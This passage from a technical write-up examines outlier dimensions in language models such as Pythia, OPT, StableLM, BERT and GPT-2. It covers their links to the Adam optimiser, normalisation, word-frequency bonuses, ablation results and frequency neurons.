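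Macocco and colleagues support specialisation by comparing the model's predictions when only outlier dimensions are kept with its predictions when only random dimensions are kept. At step 500, the one outlier dimension produced 14 distinct tokens and a random dimension produced about 20. At step 4,000, the outlier dimensions produced 136 and an equal number of random ones produced about 4,300. The contrast means little at the earliest checkpoints, because a single dimension can only rank the tokens by their weights in that dimension, or in reverse order if the activation is negative. Exact arithmetic would therefore produce at most two distinct top tokens, barring ties. The higher counts presumably come from ties, since Pythia ran at 16-bit precision. The contrast at step 4,000 is real and shows that the outlier dimensions give similar predictions in every passage, but it doesn't show that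 they took this role from other dimensions.

All of this comes from one training run. OLMo also has public checkpoints, but even in the earliest one, its outlier dimensions already behave as they do in the finished model. The original Pythia release has only one run of each size, so we can't tell from it whether a second run of the 12-billion-parameter model would produce the same number of outlier dimensions or follow the same course.

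### Why single dimensions instead of a general direction

A standing bonus for common words does not need outlier dimensions. Suppose we rotate the last-layer activations $c$ with a matrix $Q$ that preserves lengths and angles, and apply the matching rotation to the unembedding matrix $W$. The logits stay exactly the same:

$$(W Q^\top)(Q c) = W c$$

A constant vector of length 100 could lie entirely in one dimension, giving that dimension a value of 100. If we rotated the vector to spread it evenly over all 5,120 dimensions, each would hold about 1.4. The bonus would be the same, but no dimension would stand out. Training must therefore favour some coordinates for a reason unrelated to the bonus.

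Anthropic's *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* provisionally attributes this to Adam, the method used to adjust the weights of most transformers during training. In the model it describes, a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier dimensions out of 1,280. The paper defines outlier dimensions more loosely than Macocco and colleagues do, counting any dimension that was ever extreme in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens.

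To see how Adam could have this effect, compare it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training method. Both start from the gradient $g$, which gives the direction in which the training penalty rises fastest. SGD moves each weight against its own part of the gradient, multiplied by a learning rate $\eta$. Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients:

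$$\text{SGD: } w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g \qquad\qquad \text{Adam: } w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

Here $m$ is a running average of the gradient and $v$ is a running average of its square, with separate values for each weight. On the first step, the ratio is 1 or −1 for any weight whose gradient isn't tiny.

If two weights have a gradient of (10, 0.1), SGD moves the first a hundred times as far as the second, while Adam moves both equally far. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the same gradient into about (7.0, 7.1). SGD still takes the same step, expressed in the new coordinates. Adam now moves equally far along both new axes, which amounts to a step along the first old axis alone. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, unlike SGD's.

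### Experiments with different training methods

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained versions of GPT-2 with about 130 million parameters on web text using different optimizers. They measured how extreme the activations were by their kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a few very large values can raise it into the hundreds or thousands. Adam and RMSProp, which both divide each weight's step by its recent gradient size, gave kurtosis values of 140 and 70. SGD gave about 3, which is consistent with having no outliers.

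The SGD model also learned most slowly and predicted text worst, so its lack of outliers could mean that it hadn't learned enough to develop them. Caples avoided this problem by training the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with SGD until both versions reached an identical loss, which took SGD about 16 times as many steps. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. The model was tiny and learned only from simple stories, but the result can't be explained by one version having learned less than the other.

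Kaul and colleagues also developed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient before applying Adam's rule, so that the running averages no longer refer to individual weights. Together with a change to attention, OrthoAdam reduced the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without harming the model's predictions. The change to attention alone removed the heavy attention to the first token but left the outlier dimensions in place, which is further evidence that attention sinks and persistent outliers have separate causes.

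In the models with outliers, Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights acted on the outlier dimensions, including weights in the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward blocks. This matches the spikes in Pythia's last down-projection. It also suggests why the overlap there is so large. Adam's larger total updates to certain coordinates could have produced the spikes in several sets of weights at once, so the overlap need not be a simple case of cause and effect.

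### What normalisation contributes

Anthropic ruled out layer normalisation as the source of the special coordinates, but in other experiments it helped produce outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) compared LayerNorm, RMSNorm and RMSNorm without learned weights. Outliers developed with all three, and the version without learned weights had the highest kurtosis. Kaul and colleagues obtained a similar result when they replaced the separate weights for each dimension with a single shared weight. A model can therefore develop outliers without spikes in $\gamma$ and $\beta$, though these spikes may enlarge Pythia's outliers.

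Removing normalisation altogether had a much larger effect. He and colleagues replaced it with smaller layer updates and a separate limit on how sharply attention can focus. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, this kept kurtosis far lower through most of training, by up to four orders of magnitude in some layers, and the model predicted text just as well. (He and colleagues calculate kurtosis from each dimension's average size over many inputs, so their values are not comparable with those of Kaul and colleagues.) Kurtosis still rose slightly, so normalisation is not the only cause. The type of normalisation seems to matter little compared with whether the model uses any.

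He and colleagues also trace outliers to Adam's separate step size for each weight. They trained a small OPT model using their unnormalised design and SOAP, an optimiser that rescales combinations of weights. Storing the model's numbers in 8 bits raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, only from 14.71 to 14.87. With normalisation and Adam, perplexity rose from 16.00 to 63.4.

But Adam alone is not enough to produce outliers of the usual size. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, kept Adam and normalisation but changed the architecture, and their models had much smaller activations. They also found that the largest activations in a 24-billion-parameter model rose rapidly early in training, then declined as the learning rate fell. The number of outlier dimensions in Pythia also rose early and then fell, but it increased again before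 the end of training, when the learning rate was lowest. The two measures need not agree, because a model can have more outlier dimensions that are each less extreme. He and colleagues also found that outliers do not have to grow steadily.

### Artefact or useful heuristic

Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier dimensions are an artefact of the optimiser and don't represent any meaningful feature of the input. This is compatible with Macocco and colleagues' view that these dimensions implement a useful heuristic, because a constant bonus for common words is meant to be the same for every passage, so it doesn't represent a feature of the input. Training could produce the bonus because it improves predictions, and Adam could be why it is concentrated in a few dimensions instead of spread over all of them.

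*S2D* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce outliers, similarly describes the main singular directions of a model's weights as meaningful, but their extreme size as mostly a product of the optimiser. Its evidence is largely the earlier work on Adam, which shows that a model can predict well without outlier dimensions, but not that it can do so without a bonus for common tokens. A model trained with OrthoAdam might have the same bonus in a direction that tests of single dimensions would miss. One could check for this by removing the direction of the average last-layer vector from the activations and seeing whether the model predicts common tokens less often.

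Kurtosis measures how extreme the activations are, not which tokens they favour, so it can't answer this question. OPT has the most extreme outlier dimensions of the eight models, but removing them lowers its accuracy by only 0.2 points.

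## Models in which removing outlier dimensions has a different effect

OPT-13B has the most extreme outlier dimensions of the eight models, but removing them led to only about 100 fewer correct predictions out of 50,000. Gemma-2-9B made about 200 fewer. StableLM-2-12B made 9,600 fewer, the largest drop of any model, yet its predictions became less varied, while those of the other seven became more varied. These figures come from the preprint by Macocco and colleagues, who left a fuller study of these three models to later work.

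| Measure | OPT-13B | Gemma-2-9B | StableLM-2-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier dimensions | 4 | 6 | 23 |
| Accuracy, full model | 42.7% | 48.4% | 49.4% |
| Accuracy, outlier dimensions removed | 42.5% | 48.0% | 30.2% |
| Accuracy, only outlier dimensions kept | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Distinct tokens, full model | 7,911 | 8,229 | 8,029 |
| Distinct tokens, outlier dimensions removed | 9,026 | 8,539 | 1,821 |
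| Distinct tokens, only outlier dimensions kept | 85 | 79 | 96 |
| Distinct tokens, only random dimensions kept | 281 | 373 | 947 |
| Slope against word frequency, full model | 1.34 | 1.30 | 1.27 |
| Slope, outlier dimensions removed | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.72 |
| Median surprisal, full model | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Median surprisal, outlier dimensions removed | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Median surprisal, only outlier dimensions kept | 10.5 | 12.1 | 27.8 |
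| Surprisal if all tokens were equally likely | 10.8 | 12.5 | 11.5 |

### Large activations that cancel

By the rough estimate used for Pythia, the outlier activations are about 18 times as large as a typical activation in OPT and about 11 times as large in Gemma, but their combined contribution to the logits is close to zero. This can happen if the unembedding weights in those dimensions are tiny, or if the individual terms are large but cancel because they have opposite signs.

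An invented example shows the cancellation. A model has two outlier dimensions with activations of 20 and −20, and three tokens have the following weights in them:

| Token | First outlier dimension | Second outlier dimension | Outlier contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 20 × 0.15 = 3 | −20 × 0.15 = −3 | 0 |
| "river" | 20 × −0.10 = −2 | −20 × −0.10 = 2 | 0 |
| "I" | 20 × 0.06 = 1.2 | −20 × 0.05 = −1 | 0.2 |

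If one dimension raises the logit of "the" by 3 points and another lowers it by 3, setting both to zero leaves the logit unchanged, but setting only one to zero changes it by 3 points. Removing OPT's four outlier dimensions one at a time would therefore show whether their contributions to the logit are large but cancel, or are small. Macocco and colleagues removed all four together. They suggest cancellation as a possibility but do not report the separate contributions.

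The cancellation must also hold when the passage changes. If the first activation rose to 24 while the second stayed at −20, "the" would gain 0.6 points. The activations must therefore stay nearly constant, or grow and shrink together.

### Why OPT's outlier dimensions predict "I"

With only its four outlier dimensions left, OPT predicted "I" in 46,181 of the 50,000 passages, or 92%. This count shows how often "I" came first, but not by how much. In the example, "I" leads by 0.2 points, which gives it a probability of 38% against 31% for each of the other two tokens. Even with such a small lead, it will come first every time if the activations barely change between passages.

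OPT's measured contributions fit this explanation. They are close to zero both for "I" and for the outlier-neutral tokens, so the gap between them must also be small. Surprisal also suggests a nearly flat distribution. In the middle half of the passages, OPT's outlier dimensions alone gave the correct token between 1.1 and 1.7 times the probability it would have under a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Pythia's gave it about six times as much at the median.

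Macocco and colleagues suspect that "I" is a default of the model rather than something the outlier dimensions specifically trigger. But this test computes the logits from only the four outlier dimensions, so their activations and weights must determine the ranking, apart from ties, which can occur between very close scores because OPT ran at 16-bit precision. Such a small lead would rarely matter in the full model.

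"I" is also a poor guess for these passages. An accuracy that rounds to 0.0% means fewer than 25 correct answers. The preprint lists the token without a leading space, unlike most of the other favoured words, so it would rarely be correct at the start of a new word in running text.

Gemma's outlier dimensions do not favour any one token in this way. The only token on Gemma's list is a bare space, which was predicted for 1,762 passages, or 3.5% of them. The outlier dimensions in OPT and Gemma produced few distinct tokens, but even random sets of four or six dimensions produced only a few hundred. Outlier dimensions produced 37 times fewer distinct tokens than random ones in Pythia, compared with about three times fewer in OPT and five times fewer in Gemma.

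These models overlap somewhat with the other five. Removing the outlier dimensions raised the number of distinct tokens by 14% in OPT and 12% in Mistral, and lowered the slope by 0.09 in OPT and 0.17 in Mistral. The clearest difference is in accuracy, which fell by 4.7 points in Mistral and only 0.2 in OPT. OPT's outlier dimensions may also favour frequent tokens, but too weakly to change many correct answers.

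OPT and Gemma still favour common tokens as strongly as the other models do. Even without their outlier dimensions, their slopes of 1.25 and 1.26 are higher than those of the intact Mistral and Qwen. Most of the preference for common tokens in OPT and Gemma must therefore come from other dimensions.

The function of the large activations is therefore unknown. Macocco and colleagues suggest that they may work more like massive activations, which influence attention. In these two models, the last layer does not have many more outlier dimensions than earlier layers, so its extreme values could be left over from computations in those layers. They could also have the rescaling role that Qiu proposes, which this ablation cannot detect.

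### StableLM's outlier dimensions

StableLM has 23 outlier dimensions with an average z-score of 9.2, similar in number and size to Pythia's, but removing them had the opposite effect on its predictions. The number of distinct tokens fell by 77%, and the slope rose from 1.27 to 1.72. A token ten times as common as another now received about 52 times as many predictions, up from 19 times. The rank correlation barely changed, from 0.71 to 0.70, so the ablated model favoured common tokens more heavily without following their frequency order more closely.

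The change affected top predictions and also lowered the correct token's median probability from 22% to 4%. In a quarter of the passages, the correct token's probability fell below one in 4,000, a worse result than Qwen's.

At least 6,208 tokens were the full model's top prediction in some passage but never came first after the ablation. Let $w$ be one of these tokens and $x$ the token that replaced it in a particular passage. As before, $o$ is the outlier contribution and $r$ the remaining contribution. The full model ranked $w$ first and the ablated model ranked $x$ first, so

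$$o_w + r_w \ge o_x + r_x \quad\text{and}\quad r_x \ge r_w \quad\Longrightarrow\quad o_w \ge o_x$$

The outlier dimensions must therefore have helped $w$ at least as much as its replacement. The steeper slope suggests that many of the replacements were common tokens. In Pythia, by contrast, the outlier dimensions often helped the common token.

On their own, StableLM's outlier dimensions were worse than useless as predictors. They produced 96 distinct tokens, and no token that the full model ever predicts came first more than 1,000 times. The median surprisal of 27.8 is far above the 11.5 of an even spread. For a vocabulary of $v$ tokens, the logarithm of the softmax sum is at most the highest logit plus $\log v$, which gives a lower limit for the correct token's deficit:

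$$\max_s \text{logit}_s - \text{logit}_t \;\ge\; -\log p_t - \log v \;=\; 27.8 - 11.5 \;=\; 16.3$$

In half of the passages, then, the outlier dimensions put some token at least 16 points ahead of the correct one. The first quartile of surprisal is 22.4, so this lead is at least 10.9 points in three-quarters of the passages. The full model was right in 49.4% of all passages, so in at least 24% of them the remaining dimensions must have overcome a lead of at least 10.9 points.

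StableLM's outlier dimensions might lower the scores of common tokens relative to rare ones, while its remaining dimensions raise them by more. This would explain all these results. The model would predict obscure tokens when only the outlier dimensions are kept, and common tokens too often when they are removed. The outlier dimensions' strong correlations with word frequency are consistent with either lowering or raising the scores of common tokens, since the effect depends on the sign of each activation.

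The evidence for a penalty is indirect. The outlier dimensions could instead raise a particular set of odd tokens and help thousands of ordinary ones for reasons largely unrelated to frequency. Plotting the dimensions' contribution to each token's logit against the token's frequency would distinguish these explanations, but Macocco and colleagues did not report these contributions for StableLM.

### What the models' designs have in common

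The preprint includes a table of the eight models' designs. The properties below are the most likely to affect the last layer. The activation function is the formula that a feed-forward network applies to its intermediate numbers.

| Model | Effect of outlier dimensions | Tied embeddings | Distilled | Activation function | Final normalisation | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | favour common tokens | no | no | GeLU | LayerNorm | 50,688 |
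| Mistral-7B | favour common tokens | no | no | SwiGLU | RMSNorm | 32,768 |
| Llama-3-8B | favour common tokens | no | no | SwiGLU | RMSNorm | 128,256 |
| OLMo-2-13B | favour common tokens | no | no | SwiGLU | RMSNorm | 100,352 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | favour common tokens | no | no | SwiGLU | RMSNorm | 152,064 |
| OPT-13B | close to none | yes | no | ReLU | LayerNorm | 50,272 |
| Gemma-2-9B | close to none | yes | yes | GeGLU | RMSNorm | 256,128 |
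| StableLM-2-12B | do not favour common tokens | no | no | SwiGLU | LayerNorm | 100,352 |

OPT and Gemma are the only two models with tied embeddings, where one matrix both embeds the input tokens and scores the output tokens. This may matter because the weights that raise the score of "the" affect only the output in Pythia, but in a tied model they would also enter the hidden state wherever "the" occurs in the text, and every later layer would have to handle them. Training might therefore put the preference for common tokens somewhere else.

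The pattern involves too few models to establish this. Two models picked at random from the eight would be OPT and Gemma only once in 28 tries, but the preprint's table lists more than a dozen properties, so one of them may well match this pair by accident. Both models also have few outlier dimensions, which could be a cause of the weak effect or another result of the same design.

Gemma is the only distilled model in the group. Distillation trains a smaller model to match the probabilities that a larger one assigns, which gives the smaller model more information than the next token alone. Zhao and colleagues study outliers and distillation together. Distillation might contribute to Gemma's result, but it cannot explain OPT's.

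No property in the table sets StableLM apart by itself. It shares LayerNorm with Pythia and OPT, and its activation function with Mistral, Llama, OLMo and Qwen. It is the only model that combines the two, but one example is not enough to draw a conclusion. The models also differ in their training data and in many training settings that the table doesn't cover.

In a controlled comparison, researchers would train pairs of models on the same data in the same order, one with tied embeddings and the other with separate matrices. They would train each pair from several random starts, because the outlier dimensions might vary from run to run. Adding distilled versions of both designs would test the effects of tying and distillation separately and together. The models could be much smaller than OPT, as long as the versions with separate matrices first showed the bonus for common tokens.

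Separate matrices also give a model more weights. For a model of Pythia-12B's width and vocabulary, the second matrix adds about 260 million weights, or 2% of the total, but the share could be far larger in a small model. The comparison would have to correct for this, for instance by making the tied model's layers slightly wider. If the outlier contributions to common tokens appeared only in the untied models, tying would be the likely cause of the difference.

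### Earlier experiments on BERT

Several years before the work on last-layer outlier dimensions, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) reported in *BERT Busters* that removing outlier dimensions damages BERT. They looked for outliers in the weights of the LayerNorm at the end of each layer, and counted a dimension as an outlier if its weight $\gamma$ and its constant $\beta$ were both at least three standard deviations from their means in at least half of the layers.

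Two of BERT-base's 768 dimensions, 308 and 381, met this criterion. Kovaleva and colleagues set $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to zero for both in all 12 layers, which makes the two dimensions zero at the end of every layer. This changed only 48 of about 110 million parameters, but BERT's average surprisal on hidden words rose from 2.30 to 4.53, so the typical probability of the correct word fell from 10% to about 1%. Disabling two random dimensions raised surprisal only to 2.31.

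They also controlled for size, which the experiments on decoder-only models did not. Disabling the 24 largest LayerNorm constants in the whole model, together with their matching weights, raised surprisal to 3.42. Disabling the 24 largest weights with their constants raised it to 2.74. Both tests changed as many parameters as the outlier ablation did, so the damage from removing the outliers depended on their fixed position across layers as well as on their size.

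The ablation also harmed BERT on other tasks. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell by 27.9 points from 84.1%. However, when Kovaleva and colleagues removed the dimensions before training BERT for each task, performance fell by only 0.7 to 2.9 points per task, so the rest of the model could largely compensate for their removal. Training Pythia further after the ablation would show whether its remaining dimensions can also compensate, by favouring common tokens.

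Puccetti and colleagues repeated these experiments. To study the link with word frequency, they ran BERT on text and correlated the size of its activations in dimensions 308 and 381 with how common the token at each position was in the training data. For dimension 381, the correlation was strongest in the middle layers. For dimension 308, it was strong in the early layers and weak in the last ones. These correlations concern the token that BERT is reading, whereas the activation test on Pythia concerned the token that the model predicts.

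BERT adds special markers at the start and end of its input, and many of its attention heads focus on these markers or on punctuation. In an example from the tenth layer, this pattern disappeared when Puccetti and colleagues removed the outliers. Across 1,500 text sequences, tokens with larger outlier activations also tended to attract more attention. In this respect BERT's outliers resemble massive activations, although they occupy the same dimensions in every layer.

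To test whether token frequency causes the outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three smaller BERT models. The first was trained on ordinary text with a separator after each sentence, and the second on text with a separator only after every 256 tokens. For the third, they kept the sentence separators but replaced many occurrences of common tokens with random rare ones. Removing the most damaging outlier lowered MNLI accuracy by 12.7 points in the first model and 31.8 in the second. In the third, the drop was at most 2.4 points.

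This is some evidence that a skewed token distribution promotes damaging outliers. But scrambling the text also made the third model worse overall, with 76.8% accuracy compared with 79.6% for the first, and a weaker model may depend less on its outliers. Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The second model's result also shows that fewer separators do not necessarily make outliers less important.

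Word frequency cannot be the only cause of outliers, because Puccetti and colleagues also found them in a transformer trained on images. Removing two of them lowered its accuracy on a task with 100 categories from 92.5% to 84.9%. Another proposed cause is the vectors that encode each word's position in the text (Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues, *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*). A RoBERTa model trained without these vectors had no outliers, but it was also much worse at predicting words, so this experiment has the same weakness.

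### Why BERT's predictions moved the other way

Puccetti and colleagues also had BERT fill in hidden words in 200,000 Wikipedia sentences. Removing the outliers made it predict common tokens more often and rare ones less often, and RoBERTa behaved similarly. Removal had the opposite effect in Pythia, Mistral, Llama, OLMo and Qwen.

Macocco and colleagues offer two explanations, one of which is architecture. Architecture alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because StableLM is a decoder-only model and its predictions moved in the same direction as BERT's. BERT's use of text on both sides of a word may still contribute, but a model can show this change without it.

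Differences in how the papers selected outlier dimensions could matter more. Kovaleva and colleagues chose dimensions by their LayerNorm weights, and Macocco and colleagues chose them by their activations. Puccetti and colleagues also required that removing a dimension harm MNLI accuracy at least five times as much as removing others. A similar requirement for decoder-only models would probably exclude the outlier dimensions of OPT and Gemma, since removing those does little harm.

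Small differences in method can change which dimensions count as outliers. Hämmerl and colleagues found four outlier dimensions in the output layer of a multilingual sentence model at a threshold of three standard deviations and none at five. They also found several in multilingual BERT, where an earlier study had found none, but they used a different version of the model and averaged its activations over whole sentences. The same rule could therefore select dimensions with different functions in different models. This doesn't explain why BERT shifted to common words in particular.

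The choice of layers explains this better. The BERT experiments removed the outliers from every layer, which disrupts attention and everything computed from it. A model that can no longer use the context well is likely to predict common words instead. The Pythia experiment removed them only from the last layer, which left the contextual information in the other dimensions intact.

Kovaleva and colleagues' results support this explanation. Disabling the outliers in BERT's last layer alone did not disrupt the model. Disabling them in the last two layers raised surprisal to 2.67, and including earlier layers increased the damage. The comparison with Pythia is not exact, because BERT transforms the last layer's output once more before scoring the vocabulary. StableLM needs a separate explanation, because there was no later computation for its ablation to disrupt.

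The correlation with input frequency is compatible with the findings on output frequency, because a dimension can respond to common words in BERT's input and help direct attention while having little direct influence on which words BERT predicts. The correlations for both BERT dimensions were weak in the final layers, where a direct influence on predictions would matter most.

Kovaleva and colleagues removed outliers throughout one decoder-only model, GPT-2. Disabling one dimension raised its average surprisal only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six raised its perplexity by a factor of more than 300. They did not report whether the model then predicted common words more often. Repeating this experiment on Pythia and counting the predicted tokens would separate the effect of the layer from that of the architecture. If removing outliers from every layer made Pythia predict common words more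 often, but removing them only from the last layer made it predict them less often, the apparent conflict with BERT would come mainly from which layers the researchers changed.

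## GPT-2: word frequency in the last bias vector and in single neurons

GPT-2, an older decoder-only model that OpenAI released in four sizes, ends with LayerNorm, as Pythia does. The learned vector $\beta$ that LayerNorm adds last, also called the bias, therefore contributes an exact constant to the logit of each token $t$:

$$b_t = \sum_{i \in D} \beta_i\, u_{ti}$$

If $b_t$ is higher for common tokens, the model always gives them a boost, whatever the rest of the vector contains. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* by removing $\beta$ from GPT-2 and BERT and observing how the predictions changed.

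### Predictions without the bias

The researchers ran each model on 5,000 sequences of web text. GPT-2 predicted each next token, and BERT predicted tokens that the researchers had hidden. They averaged each model's probabilities over all positions and compared the result with how often each token occurs in the model's training text. Their measure of the mismatch was the KL divergence, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is

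$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P_t \log \frac{P_t}{Q_t}$$

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Suppose a corpus contains only "the" (80%) and "river" (20%), and a model gives each an average probability of 50%. With the corpus as $P$ and the model as $Q$, the divergence is 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4, or about 0.19.

A model can have a low divergence and still predict badly. One that ignored the context and always gave each token a probability equal to its corpus frequency would have a divergence of 0. But the measure uses all of a model's probabilities, so it avoids the exaggeration that comes from counting only top predictions, as in the slopes for Pythia.

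| Model | KL divergence, full model | KL divergence, $\beta$ removed | Rank correlation of $b_t$ with word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 xl | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| BERT base | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.84 |
| BERT large | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.74 |

Removing $\beta$ shifted probability from common words to rare ones. The effect was large in GPT-2 small and almost absent in the two largest versions, so most of their match with word frequency must come from somewhere else.

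The last column of the table is computed from the weights alone, so general damage from removing a large vector can't explain it. However, a rank correlation ignores the size of the constants, so a higher correlation doesn't have to mean a larger effect. Removing $\beta$ hardly changes GPT-2 xl, which has a correlation of 0.70, but changes GPT-2 medium much more, even though its correlation is only 0.43.

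BERT also has a second bias, which adds a constant for each token in the vocabulary directly to the logits. This is a more obvious place to store word frequency, and engineers often set such constants to match class frequencies before training a classifier. Yet removing this bias from BERT base raised the divergence only from 0.20 to 0.23. Models evidently don't always learn to store frequency in the most obvious place, so it is less surprising that the eight newer models differ.

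Kobayashi and colleagues also argue that the preference for common words is absent from BERT's hidden states until the model adds $\beta$. Their evidence is that in BERT base the vector just before that step is almost perpendicular to $\beta$, with an average absolute cosine of 0.08. (Random vectors with 768 dimensions would average about 0.03.) But a cosine ignores length, so a small one doesn't rule out a sizeable preference before $\beta$ is added. If the vector were ten times as long as $\beta$, a cosine of 0.08 would give it a component along $\beta$ that is 0.8 times as long as $\beta$.

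The bias $b_t$ can adapt to new text. When the researchers trained GPT-2 small further on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the correlation of $b_t$ with word frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62. Its correlation with word frequency in the original training text fell only from 0.78 to 0.73.

### Weakening the bias during text generation

To see how the bias affects longer texts, Kobayashi and colleagues gave GPT-2 the first ten words of each sequence and let it continue for up to 1,024 words, with $\beta$ multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. At each step, they drew the next token at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to 90% (top-p sampling).

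They measured diversity as the share of distinct word sequences in the generated texts, averaged over sequence lengths of one to four words. They measured quality with MAUVE, which is higher when generated texts are more like human-written ones, and with perplexity on human-written text, which is lower when a model predicts that text better.

| Model | Strength of $\beta$ | Diversity | MAUVE | Perplexity |
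|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 19.4 |
| | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 24.1 |
| | 0 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 65.9 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 14.6 |
| | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 14.8 |
| | 0 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 21.3 |
| GPT-2 large | 1 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 12.7 |
| | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 12.9 |
| | 0 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 xl | 1 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 11.4 |
| | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 11.5 |
| | 0 | 0.53 | 0.86 | 12.1 |

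In the two larger models, moderately weakening the bias made the text slightly more varied with almost no loss of quality. GPT-2 small deteriorated badly. With no bias at all, it produced strings of proper names, ungrammatical passages and so much repetition that its text became less varied. The researchers suspect that the loss of punctuation and the end-of-text token, both very common, contributed to this.

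They attribute the difference to the larger models' better estimates for rare words, which make promoting those words safer. A simpler explanation is that $\beta$ matters less in the larger models to begin with, so removing it changes them less.

The benefit also depends on the sampling method. With sampling from the whole vocabulary, halving $\beta$ lowered the MAUVE score of GPT-2 xl from 0.82 to 0.61, and removing it lowered the score to 0.24. A weaker bias adds a little probability to each of thousands of rare tokens. Top-p sampling discards most of these tokens, but unrestricted sampling occasionally picks one.

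Kobayashi and colleagues compare removing $\beta$ to logit adjustment, a technique for classifiers that must recognise both very common and very rare classes. The technique adds a term for each class's frequency to its logit during training and omits it afterwards, so the rest of the network only has to learn what distinguishes one case from another. GPT-2 keeps its bias after training, but the bias plays a similar role by accounting for word frequency separately from the rest of the network. Macocco and colleagues propose the same division between the outlier dimensions and the remaining dimensions.

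### An exact constant and an approximate one

Removing $\beta$ from GPT-2 isolates the effect of a constant better than zeroing the outlier dimensions of Pythia, Mistral, Llama, OLMo and Qwen, because zeroing also removes the part of their activations that varies with the passage.

Of those five models, only Pythia has such a bias, and it is unusually large on 20 of the model's 36 outlier dimensions. The bias may still contribute only a small part of the 5-point bonus for "the", since it mattered less in larger versions of GPT-2, and Pythia-12B is more than seven times the size of the largest version. Setting $\beta$ to zero on only the outlier dimensions would show how much the bias contributes.

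In Mistral, Llama, OLMo and Qwen, the constant has to come from activations. RMSNorm makes this harder because it divides every activation by the vector's root mean square, a measure of its overall size. Suppose a layer always writes 50 into one dimension. If the root mean square is 5, the value becomes 10. If the root mean square is 10, the value becomes 5, and the bonus is half as large. The bonus stays steady only if the size of the vector stays about the same from passage to passage or the value in the outlier dimension grows along with it. The best evidence for a steady bonus is the comparison between passages that end in "the" and in "States", but it comes from Pythia, the only one of the five models that this problem doesn't fully affect.

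The GPT-2 findings may also help explain OPT, which favours common tokens as much as the other models do even though its four outlier dimensions contribute almost nothing to the logits. Like GPT-2, OPT has tied embeddings and a bias in its final normalisation. A bias that follows word frequency could be spread over thousands of ordinary dimensions, where a search for outliers would miss it. Kobayashi and colleagues name OPT as a model to examine next. This explanation can't apply to Gemma, which has no bias in its final normalisation.

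### Neurons that follow word frequency

The last bias vector is constant, so it can't make a model more cautious in one passage than in another. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for parts of a model that can, and found some whose effect on the logits varies with word frequency.

They searched among neurons, the intermediate numbers inside a feed-forward network, rather than among last-layer dimensions. Each neuron has a list of output weights $w$, with one entry per dimension of the hidden state, and adds $n\,w$ to that state when its activation is $n$. One neuron can therefore change every dimension, and each dimension receives contributions from thousands of neurons and from all the earlier layers.

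The researchers began with Pythia-410M, a small model with public training data, and counted how often each token occurs in that data. These frequencies form the unigram distribution, and the model's predictions tended to be closer to it when the model was less certain. To find neurons responsible for such shifts, the researchers defined a frequency pattern $v$, which gives each token in the vocabulary the logarithm of its frequency minus the average logarithm over all tokens. Common tokens have positive values and rare ones negative values.

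They then replaced the activation of one neuron at a time with its average and measured how much the penalty for the correct token changed, up or down. This is the neuron's total effect. For its direct effect, they repeated the ablation but corrected the new logits $l'$ so that their component along $v$ was the same as in the original logits $l$:

$$\tilde l = l' + \frac{l \cdot v - l' \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

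If the correction undoes most of the change, the neuron acts mainly by raising or lowering tokens according to their frequency. The share of its effect that passes through the frequency pattern is

$$1 - \frac{\text{direct effect}}{\text{total effect}}$$

In an invented vocabulary of three tokens, $v$ is (2, 0, −2), and ablating a neuron lowers the first two logits by 1.1 and 0.1 and raises the third by 0.9. The component of the reduction (1.1, 0.1, −0.9) along $v$ is (1, 0, −1). The correction adds this component back, leaving every logit 0.1 lower, which does not change the softmax output. The direct effect is 0, so the share is 1.

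Stolfo and colleagues use the term "token frequency neurons" for neurons that have a high share and a large influence on the distance from the unigram distribution. They also found groups of neurons with shares of about 0.6 in GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B. Some other neurons had a negative share, meaning that the frequency part of their effect partly offset the rest.

Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia-410M moves predictions towards the unigram distribution when its activation rises. Ablating it generally made the model more confident and lowered the loss on tokens that the model already predicted correctly. The neuron therefore slightly raises the loss when the model is right, and is useful only if it lowers the loss by more when the model is wrong.

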